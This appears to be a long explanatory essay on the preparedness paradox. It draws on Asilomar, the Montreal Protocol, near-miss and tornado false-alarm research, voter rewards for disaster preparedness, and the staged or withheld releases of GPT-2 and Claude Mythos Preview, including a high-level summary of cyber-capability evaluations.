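Fredrickson proposes strict rules of evidence for judging Asilomar that exclude both the fact that the feared harms never appeared and the great benefits of the research. These rules apply Baron and Hershey's standard to a real case. Excluding the benefits is as important as excluding the absence of harm, because a critic who says that caution delayed insulin and vaccines is also judging by the outcome.

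The moratorium looks reasonable on the evidence these rules allow. Laboratory infections had killed scientists, tumour viruses had already contaminated a vaccine, and the pause lasted months. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, makes this case in his December 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. Walters contrasts the scientists' warning with the public reassurances about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic, when officials made the opposite mistake.

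If nobody could quantify the risk, as Watson objected, then nobody could call it negligible either. A rule against regulating unquantified risks would forbid precautions against anything new until somebody had been hurt.

The strictness of the rules is harder to defend than the pause. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith presented experimental evidence that K-12 rarely passed its plasmids (small loops of DNA) to other gut bacteria. One working group had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to absorb this point. Some of the reassuring evidence was therefore available to participants when they settled on very tight containment.

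How long the rules lasted also mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted research has a 2% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, an average loss of 20, and that strict rules lose 4 units of research benefit a year. If tests can settle the question in three years, keeping the rules until then loses 12 units and is worthwhile, but keeping them for ten years loses 40 and is not. If the chance of harm is only 0.5%, the average loss is 5 and even three years of rules is a mistake. Watson and Berg disagreed over which of these cases applied, and neither could have proved his view in 1975.

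The rules stayed strict for somewhat too long. The NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, and by then Singer herself was worried that it was moving too slowly. Walters mainly blames the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines, which meant that a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. Neustadt and Fineberg had found the same fault in the swine flu campaign, which had no date for a review. Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most.

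Another drawback of the rules, Fredrickson writes in the preface to the memoir, was that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". A precaution that slows research into whether it is necessary will last longer than it should, and the shortage of evidence will seem to justify it. The 1974 letter had asked for hazard experiments from the start, and the obvious remedy would have been to exempt them from delay.

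People concerned about AI have used Asilomar as a model more than once. The Future of Life Institute, a charity focused on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference there in 2017 to draw up principles for AI. Katja Grace, whose argument about false alarms appeared earlier, wrote a study of the 1975 meeting for an AI-risk institute. The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 made AI in biology one of its main themes.

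The comparison between recombinant DNA and AI is strongest on the timing of rules, since AI developers also have to set safeguards before they know how dangerous a system is, and then decide when to loosen them. It is weaker on enforcement. Federal agencies paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so the NIH could hold scientists to its guidelines by threatening their grants. Companies pay for most AI development, and no agency can enforce safeguards on them that way.

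### A world without the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

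Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine, from related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, destroys ozone even more efficiently. Over Antarctica, the reactions speed up in spring on the surfaces of very cold cloud particles, which is why the ozone hole forms there.

Governments acted in stages. Bans on CFCs in spray cans slowed the growth of production in the late 1970s, but by 1980 production was rising again as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigeration and foam. Silva recounts in a 2025 history that scientists faced resistance and misinformation from industry. An international assessment in 1985 concluded that CFCs were a serious threat, and in 1987 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their CFC production by the end of the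 century. Later amendments ended most production.

Researchers have no second Earth to compare with ours, so they have to calculate the counterfactual. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2008), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a computer model of the atmosphere that links chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds. The links matter because ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so losing ozone cools the stratosphere and changes its winds, which changes how fast the remaining ozone disappears.

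The team ran a "world avoided" simulation from 1974 to 2065, in which nobody regulated the chemicals and production grew by 3% a year, and compared it with a simulation that followed the actual decline in emissions. Ozone-destroying chlorine (counting bromine as its equivalent in chlorine) reached about 11.5 parts per billion by 2020 in the world avoided, compared with 3.8 under regulation. By 2050 the levels were 29.6 and 2.8. The natural level is about 1.2.

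| Year | What happens in the simulated world without regulation |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The world has lost 17% of its ozone since 1980, and a spring ozone hole has formed over the Arctic |
| Shortly before 2040 | The worldwide average falls below the level that marks the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 2052–2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing |
| 2065 | The world has lost 67% of its ozone, and fair skin burns in about 5 minutes of summer sun in cities such as Washington, instead of about 15 |

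In the simulation, DNA-damaging radiation increases by about 650% between 1980 and 2065. The collapse of ozone over the tropics surprised the team. It occurs because stronger upward winds cool the tropical stratosphere until the fast reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole begin there too.

The basic chemistry behind the projected ozone loss comes from laboratory measurements that don't depend on the treaty's success. The model also reproduced the observed peak in chlorine and its later fall of about 0.8% a year, though it gave slightly too much ozone overall. A simpler model with different chemistry and winds gave similar losses and the same tropical collapse. Newman and colleagues note that their simulated oceans did not warm in response to the extra CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, and that they did not simulate chemistry in the lower atmosphere. They also fixed the amount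 of each gas near the ground, although stronger winds would have carried CFCs faster to the altitudes where they break down. These limits affect the details of the projection much more than its direction.

The simulation's 3% growth rate was cautious by the standards of the time, since CFC production had been growing by 12% to 17% a year before 1974. Its weakest assumption is that nobody would have done anything for ninety years, even with an ozone hole at each pole and skin cancer rising. Governments would surely have acted at some point. The simulation therefore estimates the harm averted by regulating at all, while the 1987 treaty deserves credit only for the harm that a later treaty would have failed to prevent. That harm is still large, because the main CFCs stay in the air for decades and a ban in 2020 would have left the ozone layer badly thinned for much of the century.

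Ozone fell roughly in line with chlorine throughout the simulation, so a reader who thinks the assumed 3% growth rate is too high can use the results for an earlier year. Newman and colleagues give this as one purpose of the simulation, since nobody can know how high the concentrations would have risen.

In a later simulation, published in *Nature* in 2021, Paul Young and colleagues included the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants. They estimated that without the Montreal Protocol, plants and soils would hold 325 billion to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The extra carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 0.5 to 1.0°C, on top of the warming from CFCs. The range is wide because scientists know much less about how plants respond to strong ultraviolet light than about how chlorine reacts with ozone. Estimates of what would have happened without the protocol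 become less certain with each step from the chemistry towards human consequences.

Measurements since the treaty agree with the calculations. The chlorine that reaches the ozone layer peaked around the turn of the century and has declined since. In 2022 the UN-backed scientific panel that reviews the ozone layer expected the layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Ozone varies from year to year with weather and volcanic eruptions, so the steady fall in chlorine is clearer evidence that the treaty worked than any single good season for ozone. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work as well as it did.

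### The claim that nobody needed to worry

In July 2022 the American conservative commentator Matt Walsh asked on Twitter whether people remembered when alarmists spent years panicking over the ozone hole and then "suddenly just stopped talking about it". *Skeptic Gets Demolished For Asking Why The World 'Suddenly' Stopped Caring* (Bossinakis, 2022) reports that Walsh also said adults at the time had scared schoolchildren into thinking acid rain was a real threat. He plainly implied that the dangers were imaginary, though he did not quite say so.

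The journalist Derek Thompson replied that scientists had identified the cause, governments had believed them and signed the Montreal Protocol, and CFC use had fallen by 99.7%. Scientists still discuss the ozone layer, and a panel assesses it every four years. The ozone layer left the news because the problem was getting better.

This is a nearly pure example of the preparedness paradox, although the ozone hole did open. Satellites photographed it, and it still forms every southern spring. Walsh treated the end of the alarm as evidence about the hazard, but it reflected the response to that hazard.

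Acid rain is a more mixed case. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power stations and vehicles made rain acidic, which killed fish in lakes in Scandinavia and North America. Laws in Europe and the United States cut the emissions steeply, and many of the lakes have been recovering. In the early 1980s, scientists and journalists in West Germany also predicted that whole forests would soon die, but this did not happen. Emission cuts probably helped the forests, but drought and disease had caused part of the damage, and the predicted deaths did not come even in the years before the cuts took full effect. A sceptic could fairly have called the forest forecast exaggerated, but would still have been wrong to dismiss the damage to the lakes.

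Some people now use these episodes against new precautions. The University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"* describes online comments under news stories about English councils that had withdrawn their climate emergency declarations. Commenters repeatedly called climate change the latest in a line of hoaxes and gave acid rain and the ozone layer as earlier ones. These comments do not show that the misreading changed any council's decision, and people who already oppose climate policy may simply choose examples that suit them.

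### What made the answers knowable

Rowe and Martin could test the danger of recombinant DNA because the feared accident could be reproduced on a small scale. They could expose a few mice, watch for infection and stop if it appeared, much as companies now test whether an AI model would help somebody make a weapon. Nobody could run a trial on the whole ozone layer, but the process was regular enough to calculate. Chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way in a flask as it does twenty kilometres up, and studying the reaction does not change it, whereas people who make computer viruses change their behaviour when they are studied.

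Each method could also have produced a result that embarrassed the people who used it. Infected mice would have been a serious setback for the biologists who wanted the guidelines relaxed. Newman and colleagues began by asking whether a modern model would still predict the large losses that scientists had feared in the 1980s. If it had predicted small losses, that would have supported Walsh. Herley complained that no observation could count against security measures, but in both of these cases the results could have counted against the claim being tested.

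The results justified opposite changes to the rules. The NIH loosened its guidelines as evidence of safety grew, until most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special oversight, while governments tightened the Montreal Protocol as evidence of danger grew. Governments have to keep the protocol in force because renewed CFC production would make chlorine levels rise again. The absence of a disaster in both cases doesn't show which set of rules could safely be removed.

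## Near misses, false alarms and later protection

Studies of space missions, hurricanes, tornadoes and presidential elections have examined whether people in general protect themselves less after escaping harm, which one country's mask stockpile cannot show. People who escape by luck tend to take more risks afterwards, unless something shows them how close they came to disaster. The evidence about false alarms is conflicting, and voters seem to overlook preparedness more than they resent it.

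### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. NASA had many before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank on most earlier flights, and because the shuttles survived the impacts, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's launch, a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing, and all seven astronauts died on the return to Earth.

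Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people learn from near misses. NASA staff, contractors and students judged a fictional project manager who, short of time, had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the same flaw ended the mission. Participants judged the manager much the same after the near miss as after the success, even though the near miss had exposed a flaw that the skipped checks might have caught. They thought worse of the manager after the failure.

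In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Some of this boldness may be reasonable, because earlier safe journeys are evidence about the danger if the official estimate might be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver thinks the chance of wheel failure in a storm is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, an average of 25%. The driver then learns that the rover survived three storms. The chance of that is about 22% if the true figure is 40% and 73% if it is 10%, so the driver's estimate should fall from 25% to about 17%. But anyone who accepted the 40% figure they had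 just read had no reason to lower it.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found a similar pattern in more everyday decisions. In the first study, people who knew of a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In the second, people decided whether to leave before a hurricane, given varying probabilities of damage, and those who knew of a near miss were still more willing to stay. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts also behaved less protectively after near misses.

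The same three researchers then found a way to reverse the effect. People can think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, or as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a hurricane leaves a family's house undamaged but drops a tree on the empty car next door. The family can conclude that their street is fairly safe in hurricanes, or that somebody would have died if anyone had been in the car. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, report that people who took the first view underestimated the next danger and made riskier choices, while those who took the second protected themselves more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

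The person who describes a near miss can therefore influence how much protection follows it. After the PHP2Shell emergency, someone who heard only that no mass break-ins had occurred by the end of October might have concluded that defences had been adequate, while someone who heard about the 35 intrusions on decoy servers might have concluded that disaster had been close. A fair report would include both facts and explain which defences had worked and which had never been attacked.

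Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical decisions, and people facing a real hurricane have not always behaved the same way. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. Dow and Cutter found no sign that this scare made people less willing to leave when Fran approached later that summer. South Carolinians had seen what Bertha did in North Carolina, which may have made it easier to regard their own escape as luck.

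### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service records every warning and what followed it. A warning is a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false alarms, is about 75% nationally.

If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people in places where a larger share of warnings have been false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using American casualty records from 1986 to 2004 and allowing for differences such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths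 and 14% to 32% more injuries.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they will then miss more tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, by 2017 they had raised the threshold for issuing a warning, which meant more missed storms and less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change because false alarms were linked to deaths. But he and Sutter had also estimated that longer notice saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, so forecasters could not expect a large gain from trading one for the other.

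*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports what people did after hearing warnings, which casualty records do not show. Between 2008 and 2010, interviewers telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, people's odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and their odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

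However, people did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. The ratings did not predict whether people had acted, and in the main analysis the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict the ratings.

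Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such danger. In 2016 they surveyed 4,162 people in 12 south-eastern states, where false alarms were even more common. The share of warnings that were false alarms averaged about 87% in respondents' counties, but respondents put it at 39%. The actual share did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and people who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted.

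| Study | Evidence | Measure of protection | Link with actual ratio | Link with perceived ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher | Not studied |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 interviews, 2008–2010 | Reported action in a recent event | Less action where the ratio was higher | None |
| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 survey responses, 2016 | Reported action after a past warning | None | More action among those who thought it higher |

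### Why the tornado studies disagree

Lim and colleagues' published margins of error make it very unlikely that the odds of acting fell by 18% for each ten points of the ratio in the places they surveyed. A small sample alone therefore doesn't explain why they didn't detect the effect. Either the effect varies from place to place or something else produced it in the telephone interviews.

The way the interview study measured false alarms could have produced the link between higher false alarm ratios and less protective action. Trainor and colleagues measured each county's ratio over three years, including the year of the event they asked about, and two of their 17 events were themselves false alarms. A false alarm raises the county's ratio, and people who see no tornado have less reason to shelter, so the ratio and the lack of action could rise together without either causing the other. The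 interviews also covered only 17 counties, so the 804 participants provide only 17 different ratios to compare. Only 11% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, and the researchers urge significant caution.

The survey has a different weakness, which is that participants had to remember what they had done after a past warning, perhaps years earlier. People who thought false alarms were common had acted more often, but this may be because people who shelter are the most likely to notice that no tornado came, not because false alarms encouraged them to act. Respondents who thought warnings were accurate had also acted more often. Ratings of accuracy and of false alarms were almost unrelated, although one might expect them to be opposites.

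The casualty study deserves the most weight on whether false alarms do harm, because death records are more reliable than people's memories and surveys leave out anyone who ignored a warning and died. But the study cannot show how false alarms do harm. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing or in the time of day when storms arrive, and no statistical adjustment captures every difference. People who barely notice false alarms also seem unlikely to change their behaviour because of them, though they might be affected indirectly, for instance if their neighbours stop reacting to sirens. Repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

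Lim and colleagues asked people in surveys how they felt when a warning turned out to be false. People mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44% also said they would be more critical of it. These are predictions about their own behaviour, which people often get wrong.

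When the same researchers asked why people had not acted on a past warning, 868 respondents chose the answer that previous experience had shown they were not in danger, and 459 chose the answer that they had not believed the alert was accurate. This fits the near-miss experiments better than the idea that false alarms make people distrust later warnings.

Many people also distinguish a warning that turns out wrong from one that was unreasonable to give. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a warning given for good reason that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning given without just cause, and some of them suspected lies. The first group was judging a warning by what forecasters knew when they issued it.

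### Votes for relief and preparedness

Individuals decide whether to shelter from a tornado, but governments build flood defences, and politicians want to be re-elected. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied whether voters reward politicians for this protection. They combined American county data on the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, disaster damage, and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief meant help after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, emergency planning and training for firefighters.

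When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. By this estimate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes in either direction. Voters did not reward preparedness spending from earlier years either, whether later damage was large or small. American presidents therefore do not seem to have faced the ridicule that Roselyne Bachelot did over France's masks, but they also had no electoral reason to prepare.

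Healy and Malhotra estimated how much this cost the public. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in the next cycle alone. Flood defences keep working for longer than that, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less today. With interest at 4% and depreciation at 6% a year, the savings are worth about a third less each cycle and add up to about $15 for each dollar spent.

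The 0.105% estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 0.02% to 0.19%, so the total saving could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and governments probably start with the most urgent ones, so the next dollar would save less. But even $3 is a good return, and the government was spending less than a tenth as much on preparedness as on relief.

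Voters may ignore preparedness because nobody can observe what a disaster would have done without it. Healy and Malhotra list this among the possible explanations but did not test it directly. They found some support for another explanation, that voters may prefer payments to individuals over public projects. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as such payments, not when it was collective, such as clearing debris, and almost all preparedness spending is collective too.

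In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters are interested only in disaster relief. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Participants also rated imaginary governors who had or had not raised spending, knowing that any increase meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief.

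People may praise prevention in a survey and forget it when they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of the 11 that legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures referred to voters. The difference amounts to less than one measure, but the result is reasonable evidence that voters will pay for preparedness when asked directly.

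Both studies can be right, because Gilens and colleagues told participants what each governor had done, whereas real voters seldom hear about precautions such as a strengthened levee. Healy and Malhotra's results therefore reflect unnoticed preparedness, and the surveys show what might happen if voters knew about it. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think that people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters remain unaware of it.

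Neither study tested how people judge a costly government precaution when they know that no disaster followed, which is where outcome bias would matter most. The imaginary governors had raised spending, but participants never learned whether a disaster followed. The participants' approval therefore resembles the early support for Y2K repairs, before most Americans came to see them as a waste.

Even a terrible disaster may raise support for preparedness only briefly. Late in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, and some of the repairs were under way by then, so the true decline was probably smaller than the difference between these figures. In California, however,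 voters who had watched Katrina on television approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006. Many of them lived in Los Angeles and would gain little from it directly.

### Hazards that have never happened

Everyone in these studies knew what a tornado or a flood was. About 1,200 tornadoes occur in the United States each year, and roughly a quarter of warnings are followed by one. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. Their situation is the closest in these studies to facing a hazard that has never occurred, but even they could see wrecked towns elsewhere in the region.

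For a hazard with no precedent, the false-alarm ratio is 100% from the first failed warning until the first disaster, whether the warnings are careful or foolish. The ratio can therefore help people compare weather offices, but not people warning of something new. Tornado warnings also expire, usually within an hour, so everyone can agree on which ones were false. A warning about a new technology seldom has a date attached, so the lack of a disaster so far doesn't show that it was false. Herley found the same problem with predictions of computer attacks, and it is one reason why the charge that AI researchers cried wolf is so hard to settle.

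The two effects of near misses probably do not carry over equally to AI. People can take comfort from an uneventful year whether or not they believe that a disaster was possible. But they can feel that a disaster almost happened only if they already have some idea of how it would have unfolded. After the foam strikes, NASA engineers could have calculated what a larger piece would do to a wing. People who disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible will also disagree about whether an event was a near miss, and those who most need the warning are the least likely to recognise it.

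People's relief after false tornado warnings is also a poor guide to how they would feel about more expensive precautions. Sheltering usually takes less than an hour and protects the people who do it. A stockpile or a restriction on research costs money every year, and much of the cost falls on people who may never see a benefit. As the expense continues, they have more time to question its purpose.

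Healy and Malhotra's finding probably carries over. If presidents gained no votes by preparing for floods that voters had seen many times, they are unlikely to gain any by preparing for something nobody has seen. The support that Gilens and colleagues found is less certain to carry over, because their questions concerned natural and public health disasters, and the first survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people already knew that such disasters happen.

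## Two AI models held back from release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI and Anthropic each kept their strongest language model from the public because of what people might do with it. OpenAI held back GPT-2, which wrote passable news stories, in February 2019. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which finds security flaws in software, in April 2026. Jack Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei worked on OpenAI's 2019 announcement and later helped found Anthropic, so some critics see both decisions as the same publicity trick. Both companies later released a model, and no obvious disaster followed. But the evidence of danger is much stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2, which turned out to be nearly harmless.

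### What OpenAI announced in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could continue almost any passage in a matching style, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The possible misuses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, and spam and phishing messages.

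In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI called the decision to hold back the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same model. It hoped only that fewer would do so at first, and that people in the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly again after six months.

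In May, OpenAI settled on a staged release, publishing successively larger versions while partners studied the unreleased ones. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters (millions) | Share of the full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
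|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 | 100% | 6.91 |

People found text from the full GPT-2 model only slightly more credible than text from the half-size version, which was already public. This made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

Other findings were less reassuring. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell survey in which 72% of one group judged hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low a rate to rely on alone.

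When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found nobody doing it. It added that it could not know about every threat.

By then, the restriction was doing little to limit access to such models. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version five times as large. Other developers had published larger models since August. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

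### Whether GPT-2 was a real hazard

The lack of visible harm in 2019 was weak evidence about the full model, because OpenAI did not release it until November. The following years provide much better evidence. Once anyone could download the files, OpenAI could no longer enforce any safeguard, so a serious hazard had ample opportunity to cause visible harm.

In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) judged that all the misuses OpenAI feared had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than the company expected. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI did not foresee, the mass production of low-grade web pages for money. OpenAI had pictured attackers as skilled as its own staff, but there were few of them, and misuse spread only after companies built simple interfaces such as ChatGPT.

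OpenAI was therefore right about the technology but wrong about how soon and how badly people would misuse it. Since GPT-2 posed little danger, withholding it prevented almost no harm. Clark suspects that withholding it backfired, because people built their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can verify this, but the number of replications is consistent with it. Clark also doubts that a longer restriction would have achieved much, because the estimated cost of training such a model fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 five years later.

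### How GPT-2 became "too dangerous to release"

Within a day of the announcement, the hedges had disappeared from the headlines. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgment to OpenAI. WIRED ran a very similar headline, *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*.

OpenAI contributed to this. According to The Next Web, it briefed selected journalists in advance, in an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI's representatives later said they had been unsure the model was safe, though they had not known it to be dangerous. They were worried about text generators as a class. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher Gardner knew of. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, asked whether people should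 stop having babies, since every new human might spread fake news.

A company that says "we are not sure it is safe" has not made a false prediction if no harm follows. People remembered the statement as "it is too dangerous," which turned an admission of doubt into a failed prediction.

That version has lasted. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the headline "overwrought" in an essay, but seven years after the announcement, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still opened by attributing the phrase to OpenAI. People in tornado-prone areas barely notice how many of their warnings are false, whereas commentators on AI remember the GPT-2 warning well, and in a stronger form than the company gave it.

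### Judging the GPT-2 decision on what was known

People argued about OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model before anyone could know how it would turn out, which makes it easier to judge without hindsight. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, thought that staged release did little in this case because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

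Huyen's objection was the strongest at the time. OpenAI had conceded that others could copy the model, so it could hope to gain a few months at most. Its evidence of danger was also weak. Clark now says that the company ran too few experiments to support each misuse claim it made. For example, it tested whether readers believed synthetic news but ran no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

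On the other hand, the precaution did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the full version of GPT-2, which had no urgent use, and they had smaller versions in the meantime. OpenAI could easily reverse its decision to withhold the model, but it could not have recalled the model after publishing it. OpenAI also set a date for reviewing its decision, which the planners of the 1976 swine flu vaccination had not done, and each step of the release produced evidence for the next. Even a small chance of preventing harm can justify a delay of several months when the delay itself does so little harm.

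Withholding GPT-2 was therefore a defensible experiment. The announcement was worse than the decision, because OpenAI gave the press a list of imagined crimes with almost no measurements of how likely they were. Clark drew the same lesson in 2024, writing that "strong claims demand strong evidence".

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much stronger evidence in 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, some weeks after a data leak revealed that the model existed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had fixed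 both before the announcement.

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the public. It gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

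Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not write "too dangerous to release" in its announcement, but the phrase is a fairer summary of Anthropic's position than of OpenAI's. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 22 May, it wrote more explicitly that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such models and possibly causing severe harm.

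Saying that the delay was for repairs only partly answers Anthropic's critics. Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start, but it made general release depend on safeguards and never promised to wait until maintainers had finished the repairs.

### How strong the evidence of danger was

Much of the early evidence came from Anthropic itself. According to The Decoder, the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview produced 181. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

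The most useful independent evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

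The simulated company had no staff watching for intruders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gave it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This danger is narrower than the one Thomas Friedman imagined in his *New York Times* column, in which every criminal could hack any major infrastructure, but it still applies to a great many real organisations.

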